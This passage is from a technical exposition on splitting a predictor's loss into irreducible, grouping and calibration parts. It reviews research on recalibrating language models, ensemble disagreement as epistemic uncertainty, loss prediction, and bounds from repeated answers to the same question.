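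The split has a long history in weather forecasting. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, credit Allan Murphy with splitting the Brier score, a squared-error score, into two parts in 1972 and three in 1973. The three parts are the uncertainty of a forecast that always gives the overall frequency, the improvement from sorting cases into groups, and the calibration error. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove a two-part split for yes-or-no events under any proper score, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the three-part split to any finite number of outcomes. Kull and Flach note that none of these splits included the loss of the optimal predictor, and they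 separate it from the grouping loss.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Its three parts are the averages of $p(1-p)$, $(c-p)^2$ and $(s-c)^2$, where $p$ is the true probability, $c$ the observed frequency and $s$ the prediction. In the example, these are 0.17, 0.04 and 0, for a total score of 0.21.

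Kull and Flach give an eight-case example in which all three parts are greater than zero. Two models each give a probability of 0.9 to the same four cases, three of which are positive. One model gives 0.3 to the other four cases and the other model gives them 0.4, and two of those four are positive. A feature that neither model uses identifies two cases that are certain to be positive and leaves six with even odds.

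| Part of the log loss (nats) | Model that says 0.9 or 0.3 | Model that says 0.9 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Grouping loss | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Calibration error | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 0.717 | 0.684 |

Perfect recalibration would give both models a loss of 0.628, still 0.108 above the floor. This remaining excess is the grouping loss, which is the same for both models because they sort the cases into the same two groups.

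### Calibration is cheap

A forecaster who knows how often it rains can be calibrated by forecasting that frequency every day. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster well-calibrated but clearly useless. A text predictor can do the same by always giving each letter its overall frequency as its probability. By Shannon's figures, this predictor's loss is 4.03 bits per character. His estimate from people's guesses puts the entropy at 1.3 bits or less, so at least 2.7 bits of the loss are excess, even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

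A forecaster may not need to know the overall frequency in advance to be calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) argues that calibration can't identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. It recommends the Brier score instead, which also measures how well a forecaster sorts cases.

For a calibrated predictor, the whole excess is grouping loss, which can be anything from zero to the total loss. It equals the total loss for the predictor that predicts 0.7 on a fully determined sequence. High accuracy doesn't rule out a large excess. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives an example of a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy whose probabilities are wrong in every case. The same is true of the predictor that predicts 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 or 0.5, since guessing "one"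 every time is optimal. That guess would still be optimal if the true probabilities were 1 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, but the excess would be 0.195 nats.

Such errors matter most to the people whose risk is misjudged. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of people a 60% risk. The group may contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are equally large, the test's loss in this group is 0.673 nats, of which 0.423 are excess.

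Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a fully calibrated model's loss always equals the average entropy of its predictions. The match that Scheibner and colleagues found between the two is therefore not evidence about the size of the grouping loss.

DeGroot and Fienberg offer a way to rank some calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could imitate B's forecasts by adding randomness to A's. A calibrated forecaster that outputs 0.9 or 0.5 is more refined than one that always outputs 0.7, and it has a better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. But many pairs can't be ranked this way, and even the most refined forecaster in a group may be far from the true probabilities.

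### Splitting cases that share a prediction

The grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, which are usually unknown, but a developer can find part of it by dividing cases that share a prediction into smaller groups. If the outcome is more frequent in one group than in another, the prediction doesn't reflect a real difference between them.

Suppose a feature imperfectly separates the two kinds of case in the example. It is present in half the cases, and ones occur 80% of the time when it is present and 60% when it is absent. The average entropy within these two groups is 0.587 nats, compared with 0.611 for the whole set, so the split reveals 0.024 of the true 0.102 nats of grouping loss. The remaining 0.078 nats comes from differences within the groups, which only a better split would reveal.

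Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the loss found by any split is a lower bound on the grouping loss, and they use this bound to build an estimator. They fit a decision tree on one part of the data to choose the groups, then compare the groups' outcome frequencies on the other part. For neural networks, they apply the tree to the values in the last layer before the output.

The method corrects for two sources of bias. The first is chance. If every case really has a probability of 0.7, groups of 30 cases will still have different observed frequencies, with a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3/30 = 0.007$. With many groups, a naive estimate of the Brier grouping loss would be about 0.007 when the true value is zero. The second is binning. Few cases have exactly the same prediction, so the method bins similar predictions together, and some of the variation within a bin comes from differences that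 the predictions already reflect. In simulations, the corrected estimate came close to the true grouping loss when the groups were small enough, while the naive one was much too high.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and recalibration did not remove it. For instance, after recalibration had corrected its average confidence, ConvNeXt Tiny was still overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

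They saw the same pattern in BART, a language model fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. They found grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but no evidence of any on the familiar ones. The negative result is hard to interpret because a lower bound near zero may only mean that the tree did not split on the relevant distinction. Perez-Lebel and colleagues would also like an upper bound, to identify models with no grouping loss. For a calibrated model, an upper bound would also give a lower bound on the irreducible loss, but no sample can provide that lower bound without assumptions about the source.

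### A successful correction proves excess

Splitting groups is one example of a more general test. Take a predictor $q$, change its predictions in any way to obtain $q'$, and measure both on fresh data. The irreducible loss cancels, so

$$L(q) - L(q') = \text{excess}(q) - \text{excess}(q') \le \text{excess}(q).$$

Any improvement beyond sampling error therefore proves that the predictor has at least that much excess loss, even if the correction isn't optimal or we don't know why it works. A correction that uses only the original prediction can't reduce the loss by more than the calibration error. Bröcker shows that the best such correction replaces each prediction with the outcome frequencies observed when the predictor gives it. A correction that also uses the context can recover grouping loss. Replacing all the predictions with those of a better model is an extreme correction of this kind.

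The data used to measure the gain must be separate from the data used to fit the correction. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2012) warns that splitting the score into components on a single sample overestimates what recalibration could achieve. If a correction with 1,000 adjustable parameters were fitted and scored on the same 10,000 cases, even a perfect predictor would appear to improve by about 0.05 nats per case.

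Failing to find a correction that lowers the loss does not bound the excess loss. It is evidence only against the corrections tried, and only to the extent that the data allowed a good fit.

Multicalibration makes the search for corrections systematic by requiring calibration within every subgroup that an efficient computation can identify. Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.7 for a subgroup containing 5% of all cases, but ones occur 80% of the time there. Changing the prediction to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.026 nats in the subgroup, or 0.0013 on average over all cases. One correction may spoil the calibration of an overlapping subgroup, but the number of corrections is limited because the loss can't fall below zero. If it starts at 0.611 nats and every correction lowers it by at least 0.001, there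 can be at most 611 corrections.

A predictor that passes has no errors of this kind in the subgroups tested, which is much stronger evidence than ordinary calibration. Its excess loss can still be large. For example, a predictor that assigns probability one half to every bit of a pseudorandom generator's output passes every efficient test of this kind, up to a negligible error, although almost all of its loss is excess.

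*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also separates miscalibration from the information lost when a predictor compresses a whole context into a prediction. Calibration curves, which plot observed frequencies against predicted ones, can't show that loss, even with unlimited data.

### Calibration can worsen while information improves

The two parts of the excess, calibration error and grouping loss, can move in opposite directions during training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked both in an image classifier. They estimated the calibration error as the loss that recalibration removed. They called the remaining loss the refinement error, which is the irreducible loss plus the grouping loss. The calibration and refinement errors reached their minimums at different points in training.

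Overconfidence is a likely reason. Once a network can separate the classes in its training data, making its predictions more extreme lowers the training loss. On new data these predictions are too confident, so the calibration error rises even if the network is still learning to distinguish cases. Early stopping keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, which is then a compromise that is neither the best calibrated nor the best at distinguishing cases.

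Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the version with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log probabilities by one fitted number and rescales the results to sum to one, which makes every prediction sharper or flatter. It leaves the refinement error unchanged, because cases with different predictions still have different predictions. On three image datasets, their method generally gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were less clear.

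A rising held-out loss therefore doesn't prove that a model's predictions have become less informative. A recalibrated model is also more useful than the original for estimating irreducible loss, because its lower loss on fresh data gives a tighter upper bound.

### Recalibrating language models

By the usual measure, current base language models are well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its most likely next token with how often that token actually came next. They sorted the predictions into 15 bins by probability and averaged the gaps between the two. On the August 2026 web text, the average gap was 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 for Qwen models.

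This measure leaves out the less likely tokens, so they also tested corrections to the whole prediction. These corrections took only the model's probabilities as input, not the text. The simplest was temperature scaling. Vector scaling gave each token its own scale and offset, and the most flexible correction was a small neural network. They fitted each correction on some texts and scored it on others.

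Their own byte-level models were the easiest to test because each prediction covers only 256 possible bytes. Across 24 combinations of model size and training data, no correction lowered the loss of the pooled predictions by more than 9.0 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per byte. The neural network's gains were between 0.02% and 0.68% of the estimated excess loss, and were generally smallest for the largest models. These percentages depend on an assumed floor of 0.593 bits per byte, but for the largest models the share would stay below 1% even if the true excess were a tenth of the estimate.

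They then tested 45 public base models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. The largest gain was 3.6 millibits per byte, less than 0.34% of that model's total loss.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a gain proves at least that much calibration error, but "small gains do not upper-bound the remaining error". Their experiment with seven Pythia models shows why. The byte-model network at first made four of the models much worse, by 91 to 246 millibits per byte. The correction then failed a separate check on validation text for five of the seven, including the 70-million-parameter model. That model later had the largest gain, 3.6 millibits, when they used vector scaling and more text.

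The small gains from recalibration make large, easily corrected miscalibration unlikely. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use them to support treating the excess loss as missing information. The tests weren't meant to show that the excess is small, and comparing models shows that it isn't. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, the best correction lowered the loss by 0.23 millibits per byte. The 72-billion-parameter version's loss on the same text is about 235 millibits lower. So, apart from sampling error and any memorised text, the small model's excess is at least a thousand times the gain from recalibration. The best correction lowered the large model's loss by only 0.12 millibits, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is another 88 millibits lower.

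These findings don't carry over to chat models. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, rewards preferred answers instead of accurate next-token probabilities, so it can change both parts of the excess loss, the calibration error and the grouping loss. Suppose it only made predictions more extreme, moving the prediction in the first example from 0.7 to 0.9. The calibration error would rise from zero to 0.154 nats, but recalibration could remove it, and the grouping loss would stay at 0.102 nats. If post-training instead made a model give the same prediction in cases it used to distinguish, the grouping loss would rise, and no correction based on the predictions alone could recover the lost information.

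## Can disagreement between models reveal the excess?

If two models give different probabilities for the same outcome in the same context, at least one of them is wrong and has excess loss there. We can detect this excess without estimating the floor. Researchers therefore train several models and use their disagreement to estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty is reducible.

### Splitting uncertainty in two

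*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls the irreducible part of a prediction's uncertainty aleatoric and the reducible part epistemic. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from little data. A single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is behind it, but comparing the predictions of several models might. The models would all predict 50% in the first case, while their predictions would scatter around 20% in the second.

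The usual measure takes an ensemble of $S$ models, called its members, and averages their predictions in context $x$ to get $\bar q_x$. The disagreement is the entropy of this average minus the members' average entropy:

$$H(\bar q_x) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(q_{s,x}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mathrm{KL}(q_{s,x} \,\|\, \bar q_x).$$

Researchers commonly call it BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) because they use it to choose which examples to label. They usually interpret BALD as the epistemic uncertainty and the members' average entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty.

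Suppose one member gives "one" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, so the average prediction is 0.7. BALD is then 0.102 nats, the same as the grouping loss in the earlier example with these probabilities. This is the average excess loss of predicting 0.7 if the true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5.

A Bayesian posterior with a correct prior works the same way, but only on average over the possible truths. In the earlier example of a coin that gave four ones in ten flips, BALD across the posterior is 0.040 nats, but the excess loss is 0.164 nats if the coin's true probability of a one is 0.7.

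### Errors that every member shares

The usual reading fails when the truth is unlike any of the members. In the opening example, coloured labels determined every outcome. A hundred models that did not use the labels would all predict 0.7. Because they would not disagree, the measure would class their whole loss of 0.611 nats as aleatoric, although all of it is excess.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates this with an ensemble of neural networks fitted to a noisy curve. Each network predicted the height of the curve and the amount of noise. One part of the curve had almost no noise but was hard to learn, and regularization, which limits how closely networks fit their data, kept them from following it. The networks made similar errors there, so they disagreed little, and their noise estimates were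 much too high.

Expected loss can be split into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the central prediction across all the training sets and random seeds the developer might have used. Variance is the scatter of predictions around that central prediction. Disagreement between models can measure only variance, and often only part of it. Models trained on the same data with different seeds don't show how much their predictions would have changed with different data.

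Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, replies that disagreement can still be trustworthy locally, and proposes a test. Among all cases that receive the same combination of predictions, the variance of those predictions should equal their average squared distance from the outcome's frequency. If two members predict 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is 0.01. When the outcome occurs in 70% of such cases, the average squared distance is also 0.01, and the ensemble passes. When it occurs in 90%, the average squared distance is 0.05, so the variance understates the members' error by a factor of five. An ensemble that passes for every combination of predictions is "epistemically calibrated".

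This test can detect some shared errors, but it misses the same kind of error that ordinary calibration misses. For example, the hundred models that always predict 0.7 pass it. Hoarau states that the test uses frequencies among cases with the same predictions, whereas Jiménez and colleagues define bias by the true probability in each context.

### A bound that holds whatever the truth is

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement by how much loss the members save when they pool their predictions. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of the pooled prediction and $E$ the irreducible loss. Then

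$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{average excess of the members}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{visible part}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{pool}} - E}_{\text{invisible part}}.$$

The part of the members' average excess loss that disagreement does not reveal is the pool's own excess loss. The part it does reveal does not contain $E$ and is a lower bound on that average, just as the gain from any successful correction is a lower bound on the original predictor's excess loss.

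One way of pooling makes this bound especially simple. Average the members' log probabilities, then divide by a constant $Z$ so that the results sum to one:

$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \ln q_s(y)\Big).$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the pool's loss on any outcome is the members' average loss plus $\ln Z$. Pooling therefore lowers the loss by $-\ln Z$ whichever outcome occurs. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so $Z$ is at most one and this reduction is never negative. A developer can compute the bound from the predictions alone, and it remains valid even if test answers have leaked.

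For the members that predict 0.9 and 0.5, the pool predicts 0.75, and its loss is 0.112 nats lower than the members' average. If the true probability is 0.75, the pool has no excess loss and the members' average excess is exactly 0.112 nats. If "one" is certain, their average excess is 0.399 nats, of which their disagreement does not reveal 0.288. The bound applies to the members' average, so one member may still be exactly right, and it gives no lower bound on the pool's excess.

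### How much disagreement reveals in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the visible part on their August 2026 web text. Their main ensembles contained models that differed only in random seed. They used six to ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, and three DataDecide or Delphi models at each size. They also paired Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size.

A small ensemble shows less disagreement than a large one would, so they multiplied the measured saving by $S/(S-1)$, which is 1.5 for three members. This estimates the saving from a very large ensemble. The correction is approximate and assumes similar, independent members, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed bound.

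The next table gives some of the results, with losses in nats per byte. The visible share is the corrected saving divided by the members' average excess. The table shows it for two values of the floor from the fitted range discussed earlier.

| Ensemble | Average loss | Measured saving | Share if floor is 0.334 | Share if floor is 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.039 | 8.1% | 7.2% |
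| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 0.026 | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| DataDecide (C4), 7 million | 1.064 | 0.026 | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| DataDecide (C4), 1.28 billion | 0.510 | 0.014 | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 0.021 | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.011 | 14.4% | 8.7% |

In every seed ensemble, disagreement revealed between 5% and 15% of the members' excess, assuming a floor of 0.334. That floor is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss, so using it treats DeepSeek as a perfect predictor. A lower floor would make the excess larger and the revealed share smaller.

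Comparing a model with a better one reveals far more of its excess loss than disagreement between models does. The largest Delphi models' average loss is 0.113 nats per byte above DeepSeek's, about ten times the 0.011 reduction from pooling. Disagreement is more useful when no better model exists, but low disagreement is weak evidence that little excess remains.

Disagreement falls slowly as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it with a power law in the number of parameters and found exponents from 0.118 for the Qwen pairs to 0.200 for Delphi, so models ten times as large disagree 24% to 37% less. If the floor is at its central estimate of 0.317, the invisible part falls faster, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.33 in the public families, and the visible share therefore rises with size. If these trends continue, that share reaches 17% to 33% at a trillion parameters.

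The predicted rise depends on the floor. In the table, Delphi's share grows by about half when the floor is 0.334 but by only a seventh when it is 0.260. The share would fall with size if the floor were below a threshold, which ranges from 0.144 to 0.204 depending on the family. These thresholds are below the fitted range, but no guaranteed lower bound rules out a floor that low.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) had already found that ensemble and Bayesian measures of uncertainty follow power laws as training data increase. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such laws describe only the part of the excess that disagreement reveals. A disagreement curve that approaches zero therefore does not show that the whole excess approaches zero.

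Members that share part of their training reveal even less of the excess. In the byte-level experiments, the fitted law implies that models that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully separate runs. LoRA ensembles, which add small trainable matrices to one shared network, showed only a quarter to half as much disagreement as fully retrained branches from the same late checkpoint. Rewarding members for disagreeing increased the disagreement but also made each member worse, which largely cancelled the gain from pooling.

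Disagreement between models can disappear even when their predictions are still wrong. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image classifiers into groups and treated each group's average prediction as one member of an ensemble. As the groups grew, the disagreement between their averages on unfamiliar images collapsed. It approaches zero as group size increases without limit, even if every group makes the same mistake. The networks within each group still disagree, but someone who sees only the group averages can't detect this.

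Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way. Wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less, although their accuracy barely changed. Splitting large networks into smaller parts recovered some of the disagreement. Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible. The wider digit networks were slightly better at separating digits from unfamiliar pictures of clothing, so disagreement can remain useful for ranking cases even as its size becomes misleading.

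### Predicting the loss instead

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, include shared errors by measuring loss directly. DEUP stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. The method runs a trained predictor on held-out examples and records its loss on each one. It then trains a second model, the error predictor $e(x)$, to forecast that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise gives the estimated excess:

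$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

If every member of an ensemble fails in the same kind of case, the error predictor can learn that losses there are high, even though the members agree.

The unknown floor is still a problem because $u(x)$ depends on $a(x)$. Averaged over fresh cases, an accurate $e(x)$ equals the held-out loss, so the average of $u(x)$ is the true excess only if $a(x)$ averages to the irreducible loss. Lahlou and colleagues describe three situations. When the outcomes are known to be noiseless, as in their experiments on finding the maximum of a function, $a(x)$ is zero. When experimenters can observe several outcomes for the same input, they can estimate $a(x)$ from the variation among those outcomes. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero and treat all of the predicted loss as a cautious overestimate of the excess. That works for ranking cases if the noise is similar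 everywhere, but it does not separate noise from error.

Using the predictor's own entropy as $a(x)$ can hide the excess. In the earlier example, the predictor always gives "one" a probability of 0.7, even though red labels mark the ones and blue labels the zeros. An error predictor that sees the labels will correctly forecast a loss of 0.357 nats for red and 1.204 for blue. Subtracting the entropy of 0.611 gives −0.254 and 0.593, which average to zero over all cases, although the true average excess is 0.611.

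The difference between red and blue at least shows that the predictor is missing something. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves a general version of this. A loss forecast that improves on the predictor's own entropy identifies a failure of multicalibration, and any such failure makes a better loss forecast possible. Forecasting loss is therefore as hard as searching for miscalibrated subgroups.

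### What a larger model would know

The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be equally uncertain about both. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model's activations still distinguish the two cases.

They selected tokens where LLaMA 7B's prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, then ran the larger LLaMA 65B on the same text. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it aleatoric. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training cutoff, so the large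 model was unlikely to have memorised it.

Given one token of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 93% of the time. A threshold on the small model's own entropy was correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia articles, scored 79% on computer code. These tests left out tokens for which the large model's entropy fell between the two categories. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, the share of correct labels dropped from about 85% to 75%.

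They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put one of the small model's guesses into its context as if it came from another document, then repeated the original prompt. They expected the model to copy the guess more readily when it lacked a fact than when many continuations were natural. The method ranked pairs correctly about 70% of the time for LLaMA 7B, but only slightly better than chance for Pythia models.

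Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model also has epistemic uncertainty, so the tokens they label aleatoric do not establish a lower bound on loss.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later adapted the probe to a harder task, predicting the size of a model's excess in each context. They used the KL divergence from a stronger reference model as an estimate of the true excess. The table shows how much of the variation in that estimate each signal explained for the largest models tested in each family. A negative number means the signal did worse than always guessing the average.

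| Family | Disagreement | One model's entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

The probes were trained on only 1,152 contexts, which is few for a model with thousands of activations, so more training data might change the result. For the small byte-level models, a single model's entropy gave better predictions than disagreement did at every size.

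### Are there only two kinds of uncertainty?

Some critics object to the two-part split itself, even when it is measured well. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is usually considered aleatoric, but becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's physical state. The boundary therefore depends on how we model the situation, just as irreducible loss depends on the context the predictor is given.

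*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict. Suppose a learner starts out considering every bias of a coin equally plausible, then rules out all but two possibilities, that the coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. BALD rises from 0.193 nats to 0.693, the highest possible value for two outcomes. But if epistemic uncertainty means how many models remain plausible, it has fallen.

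Another conflict concerns the word "reducible". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no way of classifying uncertainty can make the epistemic part always equal both BALD and the part that vanishes with more training data. For example, suppose a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, will determine an outcome after deployment but has no effect on the training data. BALD is 0.693 nats and there is no noise, yet unlimited training data would leave the uncertainty unchanged, while observing the switch would remove it.

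*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to measure. "Aleatoric" has referred to three quantities that can all differ: the randomness of the data, the members' average entropy, and the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited data. In the coin example with ten flips, the entropy of the learner's prediction is 0.679 nats. If the true probability is 0.7, this entropy will eventually fall to 0.611, a drop of 0.068. BALD estimates the drop as 0.040. Neither the actual drop nor the estimate is close to the current excess loss of 0.164.

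They propose defining reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in a model's uncertainty for a stated loss, learning method and way of collecting data. They also recommend judging a model's predictions against outside data, since its uncertainty alone does not show whether they are right.

Kirsch defends BALD as a measure of how much further data would reduce uncertainty, provided that training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. Bickford Smith and colleagues agree that BALD is useful for choosing data. In their experiments, labelling the examples with the highest BALD produced better predictors than labelling those with the highest entropy, even though BALD tended to be the worse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. They suggest that BALD works because it tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which matters more when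 labels arrive a few at a time.

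## What can be learned when the same question is answered more than once?

Models that share a mistake agree with each other, so comparing their predictions can't reveal it, but a second outcome from the same source can. In the opening example, the predictor that always gives "one" a probability of 0.7 had the same record whether the outcomes came from a biased coin or were fixed by coloured labels. Pairs of outcomes distinguish the two cases, because two independent draws in the same context agree 58% of the time for the coin and always for the labels.

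### What pairs of outcomes measure

Two independent draws in context $x$ agree with probability

$$a_x = \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2.$$

Therefore, if we take one pair of answers from each of many contexts, the share of pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of the average of $a_x$. We can compute it without modeling the source, however complicated the contexts are.

Agreement gives the irreducible Brier score directly. If the score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, a predictor $q$ has an expected score of

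$$\sum_y \big(q(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x)\big)^2 + 1 - a_x.$$

The irreducible part, $1 - a_x$, is the chance that two draws disagree. (For a yes-or-no outcome scored only on "yes", as in the earlier examples, it is half that chance.)

Pairs can also be used to estimate the excess Brier score. If a yes-or-no outcome has true probability $p$ and the prediction is $q$, the expected value of $(y_1 - q)(y_2 - q)$ is $(p-q)^2$, because the two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws. The earlier predictor predicts 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.5 in the rest. The product is 0.09 for two ones, −0.21 for one of each and 0.49 for two zeros. These pairs occur 53%, 34% and 13% of the time, so the average is 0.04, which is the true excess. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.002.

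Log loss is harder because, as noted earlier, entropy has no unbiased estimator. Agreement still gives a lower bound. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p(Y \mid x)$, and the average of a negative logarithm is never less than the negative logarithm of the average, so

$$H(p_x) \ge -\ln \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2 = -\ln a_x.$$

The same inequality applies when averaging over contexts. If $A$ is the average agreement rate, then

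$$H(Y \mid X) \ge -\ln A.$$

For two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the agreement rate is 0.82 and the bound is 0.198 nats, while the true entropy is 0.325 nats. The bound is exact when every context has the same number of possible outcomes, all equally likely. It is loose when there are many rare outcomes. If one outcome has probability one half and a million others share the rest equally, the bound is 1.39 nats and the true entropy is 7.6 nats.

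The rate at which two independent answers to the same question agree gives a lower bound on the irreducible loss. This bound holds for every source, and a single answer per question could not provide it. It can also be estimated from a sample. If 82% of 10,000 independent pairs agree, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 83.3%, so the irreducible loss is at least −ln 0.833 ≈ 0.18 nats.

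For yes-or-no outcomes, pairs of answers can give both a lower and an upper bound on the entropy. If the probability of yes is $p$, standard inequalities put the entropy between $4p(1-p)$ and $(4p(1-p))^{0.72}$ bits. The conditional entropy is therefore between $2D$ and $(2D)^{0.72}$ bits, where $D$ is the average disagreement rate. In the example above, $D$ is 0.34, so the conditional entropy is between 0.471 and 0.525 nats. The predictor's loss is 0.611 nats, so its excess is between 0.086 and 0.140 nats. The true excess is 0.102 nats.

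More draws tighten the lower bound, because entropy can also be written as

$$H(p_x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{j} \Pr(\text{none of the next } j \text{ draws repeats the first}).$$

With $k$ draws we can estimate the first $k-1$ terms of the series without bias. The missing terms are never negative, so on average the estimate does not exceed the full sum. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average estimate is 0.225 nats with three draws and 0.303 nats with ten.

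### Why this does not rescue long texts

Two people who continue the same story for 1,000 tokens will almost never write the same words. If a billion pairs of continuations contain no match, we can be 95% confident only that the agreement rate is below three in a billion. The bound is then 19.6 nats per continuation, or 0.02 nats per token.

Repeated answers agree on the next word much more often than on a whole text. The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of each word given the words before it, so repeated samples of the next word at every position would be enough to estimate it. But ordinary text contains only one next word for each long context, and the author can't write it again without remembering the first attempt.

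### Training a model on pairs of answers

A model can learn regularities between two answers even if they never match exactly. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, with the first answer visible while it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer helps unless the model already has the true probabilities, in which case the answer adds no information. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour only when unsure.

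In the example with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a calibrated pair predictor gives the first answer a 0.7 chance of being "one". After seeing a one, it raises the chance for the second answer to 0.757. In general, the quantity

$$q(y)\,\big(q(y \text{ again} \mid y) - q(y)\big)$$

equals the average squared distance between $q(y)$ and the true probability, among cases that receive the same pair prediction. Here it is $0.7 \times 0.057 = 0.04$. Johnson and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs is equivalent to what they call second-order calibration, which requires a model to report correctly how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it fails to distinguish.

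Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced the dataset and reports that it contains 511,400 human judgments, or about 50 per image. Johnson and colleagues treated the share of people choosing each class as the true probability. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each picture. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with its actual squared error, summed over classes.

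| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its disagreement did not change. Pair prediction tracked the increase.

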